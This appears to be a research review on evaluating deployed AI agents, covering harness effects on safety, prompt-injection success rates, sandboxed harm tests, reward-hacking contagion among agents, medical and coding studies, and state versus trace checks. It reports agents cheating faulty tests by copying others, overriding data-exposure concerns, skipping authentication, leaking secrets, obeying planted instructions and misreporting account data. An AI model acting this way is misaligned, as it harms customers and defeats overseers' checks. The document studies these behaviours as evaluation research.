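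The 0.5% also leaves out the interaction between model and harness. For any one benchmark:

change for a model in a harness = average change in that harness + interaction

The average change can be near zero while the interactions are large, because they cancel out across models. This happened with map-reduce on the sycophancy benchmark. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not simply agree with the user:

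| Model | Alone | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| **All five** | **33.8%** | **34.2%** | **+0.4** |

Map-reduce made no difference on average, but it changed Opus's result by 17 points. A developer who relied on the average would also choose the wrong model for map-reduce, because Opus was the most resistant of the five on its own but only third in map-reduce.

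Gringras found a possible reason for the split. When a model divided the question into parts, it sometimes repeated the user's politics or opinions in them. Opus did this for about half the questions and Llama for about a quarter. Opus resisted agreeing in 18.7% of cases where it repeated the user's views, compared with 46.0% elsewhere. Gringras looked for this correlation after seeing the results, so the repetition may not be the cause.

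### Harnesses with tools and files

The harnesses in Gringras's main experiment mostly rearranged questions. Companies usually deploy harnesses that can also open files, run programs and send messages, and choose them to make the model more capable. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected results from a public test of fixing software bugs, in which the best and worst harnesses for the same model differ by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 22.8 points between the Claude models in one harness. But a harness that helps one model may help another less. One elaborate harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with an older Claude model and by only 5.5 with a stronger one. In the paper's own experiments, some added components lowered performance, including one that shortened the agent's record of its earlier work.

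Safety is even less predictable. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four unchanged GPT models alone and in each of five harnesses built for scientific research. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests three times in each setup and counted an attack as successful if any of the three responses gave harmful help.

GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful help on 2% of the plain requests. The rate was 24% in the Biomni harness, 72% in DrugAgent and 2% in STELLA. GPT-6-Luna did not become more compliant with plain requests in any of the five harnesses. Across all 20 pairings of model and harness, the median change was one percentage point, and in half of them the rate stayed the same or fell.

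An automated attacker that adapted to the model's replies had more success. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, but on between 38% and 60% in the five harnesses. Against GPT-5.2 alone it succeeded on 56% of requests, and the harnesses changed that figure by between −20 and +20 points. Lee and colleagues did not test which part of a harness caused the changes. With only 50 requests, a difference of two or four points is one or two requests, but the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance.

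Lee and colleagues counted harmful text, whereas *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) checks whether coding agents actually do damage in a sandbox, for example by sending a secret to an outside server. It pairs each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin that requires much the same work, because an agent could otherwise look safe merely by being unable to finish anything. The researchers counted a risky task only if the agent completed its twin in all four runs, and they scored the task as harmful if any of its own four runs caused harm. This standard is strict, because if each run had a 20% chance of causing harm, independently of the others, 59% of tasks would count as harmful.

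In OpenAI's Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol each completed 97.2% of the twins, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the risky tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol on 63.6%. Because the harness was the same, the difference comes from the models, and it shows that ability is a poor guide to safety.

GLM-5.3's harm rate depended heavily on the harness. The model caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the twins in both. It ranked second safest of 11 models in mini-SWE-agent and seventh of nine in Codex. The other ten models varied far less, with a gap of 6 to 15 points between each model's highest and lowest harm rates across harnesses.

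Feng and colleagues suspect that standing instructions are part of the reason. Codex includes an instruction to keep going until the request is fully resolved, and mini-SWE-agent does not. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously and went ahead. In another run with the same instruction, it stopped. Kimi-K3's overall rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, so the instruction can't have the same effect on every model.

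The researchers had also switched off the permission checks in Codex and in Anthropic's Claude Code, so they measured their rates without some of the harnesses' usual safeguards. A company could leave these safeguards on.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary tasks in which a file, message or other material contained a malicious instruction. They ran each task three times in simulated workspaces. Four models ran in all three harnesses, and the attacks succeeded at these rates:

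| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

The effects of model and harness do not simply add together, so a developer cannot test every model in OpenClaw, test DeepSeek in all three harnesses, and calculate the rest. DeepSeek's rate is 11.4 points higher in Hermes than in OpenClaw. The same increase would put GLM-5.2's rate in Hermes at about 66%, but it is 24%. An LLM judge graded the runs, but it agreed with programmed checks about 90% of the time, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain a difference of 42 points.

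GLM-5.2 completed 95% of its assigned tasks in OpenClaw and 93% in Nanobot. In OpenClaw it flagged a specific risk in 92% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 55%. Bai and colleagues suggest that harnesses differ in how they show the model where text came from and who authorised it, but they did not test this separately.

*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, offers weaker evidence for the same argument. It tested attacks on two models that are now old, first alone and then inside a six-agent system that analysed sales. Alone, 39% of attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B and 50% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Inside the system, when attacks arrived as user messages, the order reversed, with 57% succeeding against GPT-OSS-20B and 28% against Gemini.

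The first gap, between 15 successes in 38 attempts and 22 in 44, is small enough to be due to chance. The rates inside the system are for prompts that had already worked on the model alone, so they can't show whether the system was more or less vulnerable overall. The paper's figure of "24-60% higher" success where agents call tools is a relative increase. The difference was nine percentage points in both models, from 37% to 46% in one and from 15% to 24% in the other.

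### Why the studies disagree about size

Gringras found average effects of a few points at most, except for map-reduce, while the later studies report differences of up to 70 points. Some of this disagreement comes from comparing averages with extremes. The 70-point rise is the largest result among Lee's 20 pairings for plain requests, and most of the others are close to zero. Gringras also found extreme cases, such as a 47.5-point variation in DeepSeek's truthfulness score across the four arrangements.

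The harnesses also differed. None of the harnesses in Gringras's main experiment opened files, so a malicious instruction in a file could not affect them. Bai's and Feng's results therefore include dangers that did not exist in Gringras's experiment. Their results show that one harness can be much safer than another for the same model. But neither Bai nor Feng tested the models without a harness, so we can't tell from their work how well an ordinary safety score for the model would have predicted either result.

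Feng's and Bai's studies also differ on whether the model or the harness matters more. For most of Feng's models, changing the harness had a modest effect compared with changing the model. In Bai's study, the same four models had an average attack success rate of 33% in Nanobot and 55% in OpenClaw, so the harness itself had a large effect. Three harnesses are too few to show which pattern is typical.

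The studies agree more closely that the same harness can make one model safer and another less safe, and that the safest model in one harness is often not the safest in another. Good performance on ordinary tasks does not predict these differences.

### When agents copy one another

A harness can also show an agent what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of those other agents cheats, in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could pass by writing code to fit the faulty test, but the instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

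When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

A calculation that treats the agents as independent would get this badly wrong. If each of 16 agents had a 7% chance of cheating, a team would have about one cheater on average, and about 69% of teams would have at least one. But if an accepted cheat led 94% of the agents to cheat in the next round, that would be about 15 of the 16. The team's behaviour would then depend mostly on whether any agent cheated first and whether the automatic test accepted the cheat.

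Part of the increase came from the team instructions rather than from teammates. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had not seen each other's work, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

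In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent score in a component-level evaluation. But the reviewer didn't stop the cheating, because the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record and showed other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that saw them, 59 cheated too.

Vaid also tested larger groups. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

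The effect did not always last. On a second problem, agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. New agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

It also did not affect every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

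The experiments are strong evidence that exposure causes copying, because Vaid changed what agents saw while keeping the model and task the same. They are weaker evidence about how often copying happens in deployed systems, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had a flaw that made cheating the only way to pass. Refund agents that share a case history could have a similar problem. If the history shows that another agent skipped the identity check and the refund went through, the next agent may skip it too. Testing that agent with an empty history would not reveal this.

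### Testing the assembled system

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems by who governs them. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may run agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The framework looks beyond single agents because failures can arise from their interactions, and because no single organisation can control all the agents in the second and third arrangements. An insurer can test its own claims agents together, but a shop can't do the same with its refund agent and its customers' shopping agents, because it doesn't control the shopping agents. Reid and colleagues list ways to evaluate multi-agent systems among the methods that researchers still need to develop.

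Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic change, but the amount of testing required is one obstacle. Feng and colleagues needed 86,496 runs and more than nine billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) to test 51 combinations. At that rate, adding one model in five harnesses takes another 8,480 runs. The numbers grow faster when agents interact, because two companies with 50 versions each have 2,500 possible pairs. Since the effect of each component depends heavily on what it is combined with, a developer can't safely test a few combinations and calculate the results for the others.

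Researchers already save money in ways that make their tests less informative. Hu and colleagues cut the step limit from 1,000 to 300 on a benchmark where agents write whole programs. Lee and colleagues ran their adaptive attack only once because of its cost, so they can't say how much its results vary between runs.

A test of the assembled system can also be unrealistic. Bai and colleagues disabled outside network access and simulated services such as payments. This is sensible when the test contains attacks, but it doesn't show how the real services would have behaved. Agents may also behave differently if the environment looks like a test. Feng and colleagues point out that this could bias the results either way, since an agent might take more risks if it seems to be tested for ability and fewer if it seems to be tested for safety.

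The parts of a deployment that the tester doesn't own are the hardest to reproduce. A shop can run its own refund agents together in a sandbox with the real harness and a copy of the database, but it has to simulate the customers and any agents they might send.

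## What happens when people use the model's answers

Customers are hard to simulate because they decide what to tell the agent and, when it only gives advice, whether to follow it. Either decision can keep them from getting or using a correct answer. Researchers have measured these effects mainly in medicine and, more recently, in software development.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of medical problems that could arise at home. Three doctors had drafted the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.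 The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people at choosing a course of action and significantly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of just under half.

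The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and users in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was about 12 points, rather than 60, for the course of action, where everyone chose one of five options.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 people added more later. People then left many of the relevant conditions out of their final answers. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final answers, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

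The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human users did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

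The participants were not ill, and the researchers collected the data in autumn 2024 using models that are now old. A newer model's questions may be better, but its exam score would not show whether they are.

### Dividing up the gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used Bean's data to estimate how much each difference between the benchmark and real use contributed to the gap:

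| What the score measures | Relevant condition named | Points lost | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' full scenario | 95% | | |
| Model's answer to one message in a patient's own words | 83% | 12 | 87% |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 | 77% |
| Person's final answer | 34% | 30 | 53% |

The first two losses arose because the benchmark assumed that patients write like doctors and say everything in one message. The paper calls these task assumptions. Anyone with a sample of real conversations can test them by comparing the conversations with the benchmark's prompts and responses, and can then build a better benchmark.

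The last loss comes from the outcome assumption that people will adopt the model's answer as their own. Conversations alone can't test this, because it concerns what people do afterwards. Another outcome assumption is that the measured result can stand in for the patient's health, as with any surrogate endpoint. Testing outcome assumptions takes a behavioural study or a trial. Raman and colleagues suggest checking the task assumptions first, then running studies or trials only for the outcome assumptions that matter most.

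By this calculation, better benchmarks could account for about half of the gap. But the split depends on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this for individual assumptions, but they say the task assumptions' total of 31 points is the same in any order. That is true only if both task assumptions come before the outcome assumption. If people keep 53% of correct suggestions regardless of how the model arrived at them, taking the outcome assumption first lowers the score from 95% to about 50%. This is a loss of 45 points, which leaves 16 for wording and conversation. People's choices then account for almost three-quarters of the same 61-point total.

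The figures also come from one experiment with ten scenarios and three models, and Raman and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not as typical values.

The two kinds of assumption are also harder to separate in practice. Testing the task assumptions here required transcripts from real people, but what people say depends partly on what the model asks them, so old transcripts can't fully show how they would talk to a new model. With a good enough simulated patient, a benchmark could test part of the outcome question, but researchers would have to compare the simulation with real people to know that it was good enough.

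For the refund agent, the shop could use its logs to check whether its test customers write like real ones. If the agent tells customers to post the broken kettle back before it refunds them, the shop can find out how many do only by following up.

### Advice that health workers liked

People can also approve of advice that does little good. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently. In about 450 visits, the physician also rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

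The health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The advice did not direct tests to the right patients either. The revised plans added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each. They also dropped 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them was a saving, but one would have been positive. For that patient, the model had advised making sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

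Abaluck and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Based on their figures, the health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, so they were hardly filtering the advice.

But the advice was also poor, since only 53% of the recommendations were in line with the physician's plan. Giving the model the physician's notes on the symptoms raised that share only slightly.

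Academic doctors read the notes for 59 of the patients but never met them. By their ratings, the advice cut the share of plans with errors by 16 points. By the ratings of the physicians who had treated the same patients, the drop was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Either group may be right, since the treating physicians had met the patients, but the academic doctors had more training and may have known more about long-term risks. Like the academic doctors, an LLM judge that grades an agent's transcripts has only the written record.

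*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Kenya that followed patients for 14 days. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a model that commented on their notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the model. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

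The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit. As with the two imaginary hospitals, it was easier to see a change in care than its effect on patients.

Clinicians in Kenya also often did not fully follow good advice. The model raised a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the clinicians followed only 20% in full and another 57% in part. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

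People with a model sometimes do better than people without one. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical training may help people describe a case and recognise a good answer, but the trial differs from Bean's in too many ways to be sure.

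### More code and slightly more software

A programmer's work also passes through other people before it reaches users. The programmer saves changes as commits and bundles them into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review. Eventually the project publishes a release.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers before and after they adopted AI tools, using data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matching each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using every generation of tool, including autonomous agents, raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The release figure excludes autonomous agents, which do not publish releases themselves, so the comparison slightly overstates the gap. Without agents, commits rose by about 140%.

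The gains shrink at almost every stage:

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work:

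growth at a stage = [0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which the previous stage grew. The constants were chosen to fit the autocomplete figures. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59% and, four stages later, releases by about 9%. If the model is right, writing code even faster would hardly increase releases unless the later stages also became faster.

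The formula's good fit is weak evidence, since it has two adjustable constants and only five figures to match. With the same constants, it greatly underestimated the growth in files, commits and pull requests for agents that work alongside the developer. The researchers suggest this is because these agents also help with later stages, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Other factors could explain part of this pattern. AI tools tend to write longer code, which inflates the line count but not the number of releases. Releases also take time, and the effect on them built up gradually over the 30 weeks. A team that releases monthly may also keep that schedule and put twice as much into each release.

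### What one company did about review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software firm's internal records to examine code review as a possible bottleneck. The study followed 802 developers at the firm, whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

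This doesn't contradict the GitHub study, because pull requests are a middle stage and He and colleagues did not measure releases or use.

The number of pull requests at the firm tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, yet the share of pull requests that the firm merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The firm kept up partly by having people review a smaller share of them. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

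The flat revert rate is therefore only moderately reassuring. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were looking.

Other developers also report more review work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

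Review can't explain what happened to software after release. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

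Raman and colleagues contrast healthcare with coding, where they think tests represent real use because developers can run code in a sandbox. A sandbox can show whether code passes its tests, but not whether a colleague will read it or a customer will want the result.

### When the agent acts without a person

An agent that acts on its own answers avoids one of these losses because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to follow its advice. The refund agent, for example, pays the customer $60 itself. In Bean's experiment, the success rate fell from 64% to 34% at the step where people decided whether to follow the advice.

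Acting directly on a model's answers helps only if the answers are good. In Nigeria, following every recommendation would have produced a net 0.66 changes per patient towards the physician's plan, compared with 0.30 from the recommendations that health workers followed. But for laboratory tests, following every recommendation would have moved plans further from the physician's than the health workers' choices did. A person who can't tell good advice from bad mostly weakens the effect of the advice, whether helpful or harmful.

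Suppose an employee must approve each refund the agent proposes, and rejects 15% of the wrongful ones and 10% of the rightful ones. Removing this check would increase wrongful refunds by about 18%, and the 10% of rightful refunds that the employee rejects would be paid. If the employee instead caught 90% of the wrongful refunds, removing the check would increase them tenfold. The traces record how often the employee rejects a refund, but the shop must find out which refunds were wrongful to know which case applies.

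Autonomy helps less with missing information. The agent can look up an order itself, but it still depends on the customer to say that the kettle arrived broken. It may also lose a source of correction, since some participants in Bean's study noticed the model's mistakes and redirected it.

The work of checking tends to move elsewhere. At He's company, automated reviewers took over much of it, and any faults they miss will reach customers. An agent's autonomy also doesn't create demand for an unwanted app or remove the other factors that affect a patient's recovery.

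A shop that stops requiring employees to approve refunds can't assume its past loss rate will continue, because that rate excludes the wrongful refunds employees rejected.

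## Checking the final result or the steps that led to it

A shop that stops having employees approve refunds needs another way to grade its agent's runs. A state check inspects what has changed by the end of a run, such as files, database entries and payments. A path check inspects the steps the agent took, as recorded in the trace. A program or an LLM judge can do either check, and a run that passes one check may fail the other.

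### Four ways a refund can go

Suppose the shop tests its agent in a sandbox, where the tester knows which customers are impostors. The agent must verify identity before it pays.

| | Agent verifies identity | Agent skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Right result** | The real customer gives the right details and gets $60. The run passes both checks. | The real customer gets $60 without giving any details. The run passes the state check and fails the path check. |
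| **Wrong result** | An impostor gives stolen details and gets $60. The run fails the state check and passes the path check. | An impostor asks for $60 and gets it. The run fails both checks. |

When the agent pays the real customer without checking their identity, the database ends up the same as if the agent had followed the rule. But the agent didn't know that the customer was genuine, and it would probably have paid an impostor too.

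A score based only on final states can be higher for an agent that skips identity checks than for one that does them. Suppose 1 in 100 test customers is an impostor. An agent that pays everyone without checking passes 99% of its runs. An agent that checks everyone and stops every impostor, but enters the wrong amount in 2% of runs, passes only 98%.

The path check has the opposite weakness. An owner who looked only at paths could see a perfect score while losing money to thieves who use stolen details.

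A path check can also cover too few steps. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical health agents that both make correct tool calls. One books an appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks, spots a possible drug interaction and arranges an urgent video consultation. Both get the same score for workflow accuracy, but the first scores far lower on safety and triage. In tests of ten real models, triage pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%.

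At least in medicine, researchers check an agent's steps less often than its results. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most emphasised measures of task performance such as accuracy. The studies assessed the reliability of the process less consistently.

### Using both checks on the same run

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) combined the two checks in 356 tasks, where agents used a real file system, browser and command line inside a sandbox. For each task, a script inspected the final environment for a specific harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. An LLM judge then read the trace for unsafe actions, including failed attempts, which left nothing for the script to find.

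The researchers tested seven models and calculated rates of unsafe behaviour only for runs that reached the risky part of the task. The judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of these runs, depending on the model, and the scripts found harm in 32% to 52%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that the judge and the script disagreed in only 5.7% to 15.0% of cases, but they counted only cases where the judge called a run safe and the script found harm. With GPT-4o, the judge flagged 66% of runs and the script 33%, so at least 33% of all runs must have been flagged by the judge but not the script. With Claude Sonnet 4, the judge and the script each flagged 49.06% of runs, and the reported disagreement was 15%. For the totals to match, an equal number of runs must have gone the other way, so the full disagreement was about 30%.

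The judge also missed many unsafe runs. Human reviewers rated 72% of a sample of GPT-4o runs unsafe, while the judge rated 36% of them unsafe. It often mistook a login or tool error for a sign that the agent had never reached the risky part. It also overlooked agents that carried out an unsafe request without saying they agreed to it.

The state check was a script and the path check was a language model, so these results can't show how much of the difference comes from the evidence and how much from the type of checker. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) separated the two by giving the same model the same definitions of harm and letting it see either the trace or the final environment, which it could inspect with read-only tools. Of 127 harms, the model found 66 both ways, 33 only from the environment and 10 only from the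 trace. It missed the other 18.

Inspecting the environment caught 78% of harms and reading the trace caught 60%, but this comparison depends heavily on how the researchers chose the harms. In two of the three test sets, they confirmed each harm by inspecting the environment, so a harm that left no mark there could not count. In one of these sets, which used a web browser, the environment judge caught 95% of harms and the trace judge caught 23%. The comparison leaves out about a third of the browser runs because the environment judge gave no verdict on them. In the third set, people had labelled the harms from the traces, and the trace judge caught slightly more than the environment judge (67% to 64%).

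In most of the harms found only in the trace, the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. But a trace may show only that the agent sent a file to a staff mailing list, while the list's membership shows that one address belongs to an outsider.

Flagging a run when either judge reported harm caught 86% of harms, but it also raised false alarms in 15 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the trace judge alone. On the set with human labels, a single judge given both kinds of evidence caught 69% of harms, compared with 77% for two separate judges. The single judge also made about half as many tool calls as the judge that saw only the environment. It apparently investigated less once it had an account of what had happened, which is a good reason to keep the two checks separate.

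### Correct results by improper means

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted how often a successful run involves a faulty procedure. They used τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated shop or airline customers and are graded mainly on whether the database ends in the right state. An LLM judge then checked each run for six kinds of fault.

| Model and setting | Passed the benchmark | Passed with no fault |
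|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one fault. In the shop, Mistral beat Kimi on final results but fell behind once faults were counted. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed faults in 124. The judge's flags were therefore mostly right, but this doesn't show how many faults it missed.

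"Procedure" is a broad term here, because the judge also failed runs in which the agent misstated a policy, misreported data, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. Actions or decisions that broke policy made up only 24% to 35% of the errors in the airline runs.

Some of the other faults are better described as bad results that the database doesn't record. Kimi told one customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. The booking was correct, but the customer could have spent six hours waiting at the airport. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its note when it transferred the customer to an employee. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, but the employee might have paid compensation that the customer was not due.

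*PROBE* (2026) gives a clearer case of a good result reached improperly: an agent books a flight before the customer has confirmed the itinerary and price. If the customer would have agreed anyway, the final state is the same as if the agent had waited, but another customer might not have agreed.

### Near misses and harmless deviations

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. On a later version of τ-bench, the tool found at least one broken rule in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score, though not every broken rule deserves attention.

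Most of the violations were trivial. The instructions told agents not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude did both at once 449 times, well over half of its recorded violations. The evaluation tool also flagged Claude for telling a customer that an itinerary "now makes more sense", because the rules banned subjective comments.

OpenAI's o4-mini never broke the rule about messages, and it had the best score of three models for following the required workflow (81 out of 100, against 64 for GPT-4.1 and 59 for Claude). But it was the only one that changed customers' accounts without the required authentication, and it did so seven times. A buyer could not have learned this from the benchmark's own scores, since all three models succeeded in about 40% of runs.

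When an agent makes a change for an honest customer without authenticating them, nobody loses anything, but the same mistake might cause harm with an impostor. Evaluators won't see this near miss if they check only the final state. If they record every deviation, they may still overlook it among hundreds of formatting errors. Sharma and colleagues warn of this "alert fatigue" and suggest sorting violations by severity.

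The refund shop could rank violations by how much they would cost in less lucky circumstances. If 1 in 100 customers is an impostor and a wrongful refund costs $60, a skipped identity check costs 60 cents on average, while a badly formatted message costs nothing. If fraudsters learn that the agent skips checks and come to make up half the customers, each skipped check costs $30. The weight given to a violation should reflect the customers the agent could face, not just the ones in the test, as well as the rest of the system, such as any lock on the refund tool.

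### When a good run fails the check

In guidance published in January 2026, Anthropic warns against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls. It calls such tests "overly brittle" because agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not expect, and recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took. Yet the guidance's refund test, described earlier, requires the agent to call the identity check.

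These positions are compatible, because a required step is much less restrictive than a required sequence. Suppose the agent must verify identity, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm the payment method before it pays a refund. It can do these four things in 24 sequences. A test that requires one exact sequence rejects the other 23. A test that requires only that verification come before the order lookup, to protect the customer's data, accepts 12. The shop should require a step, or a particular sequence of steps, only if it can say what would go wrong otherwise.

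State checks can be just as rigid. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to help a customer. The run failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. (The airline might prefer to close the loophole.)

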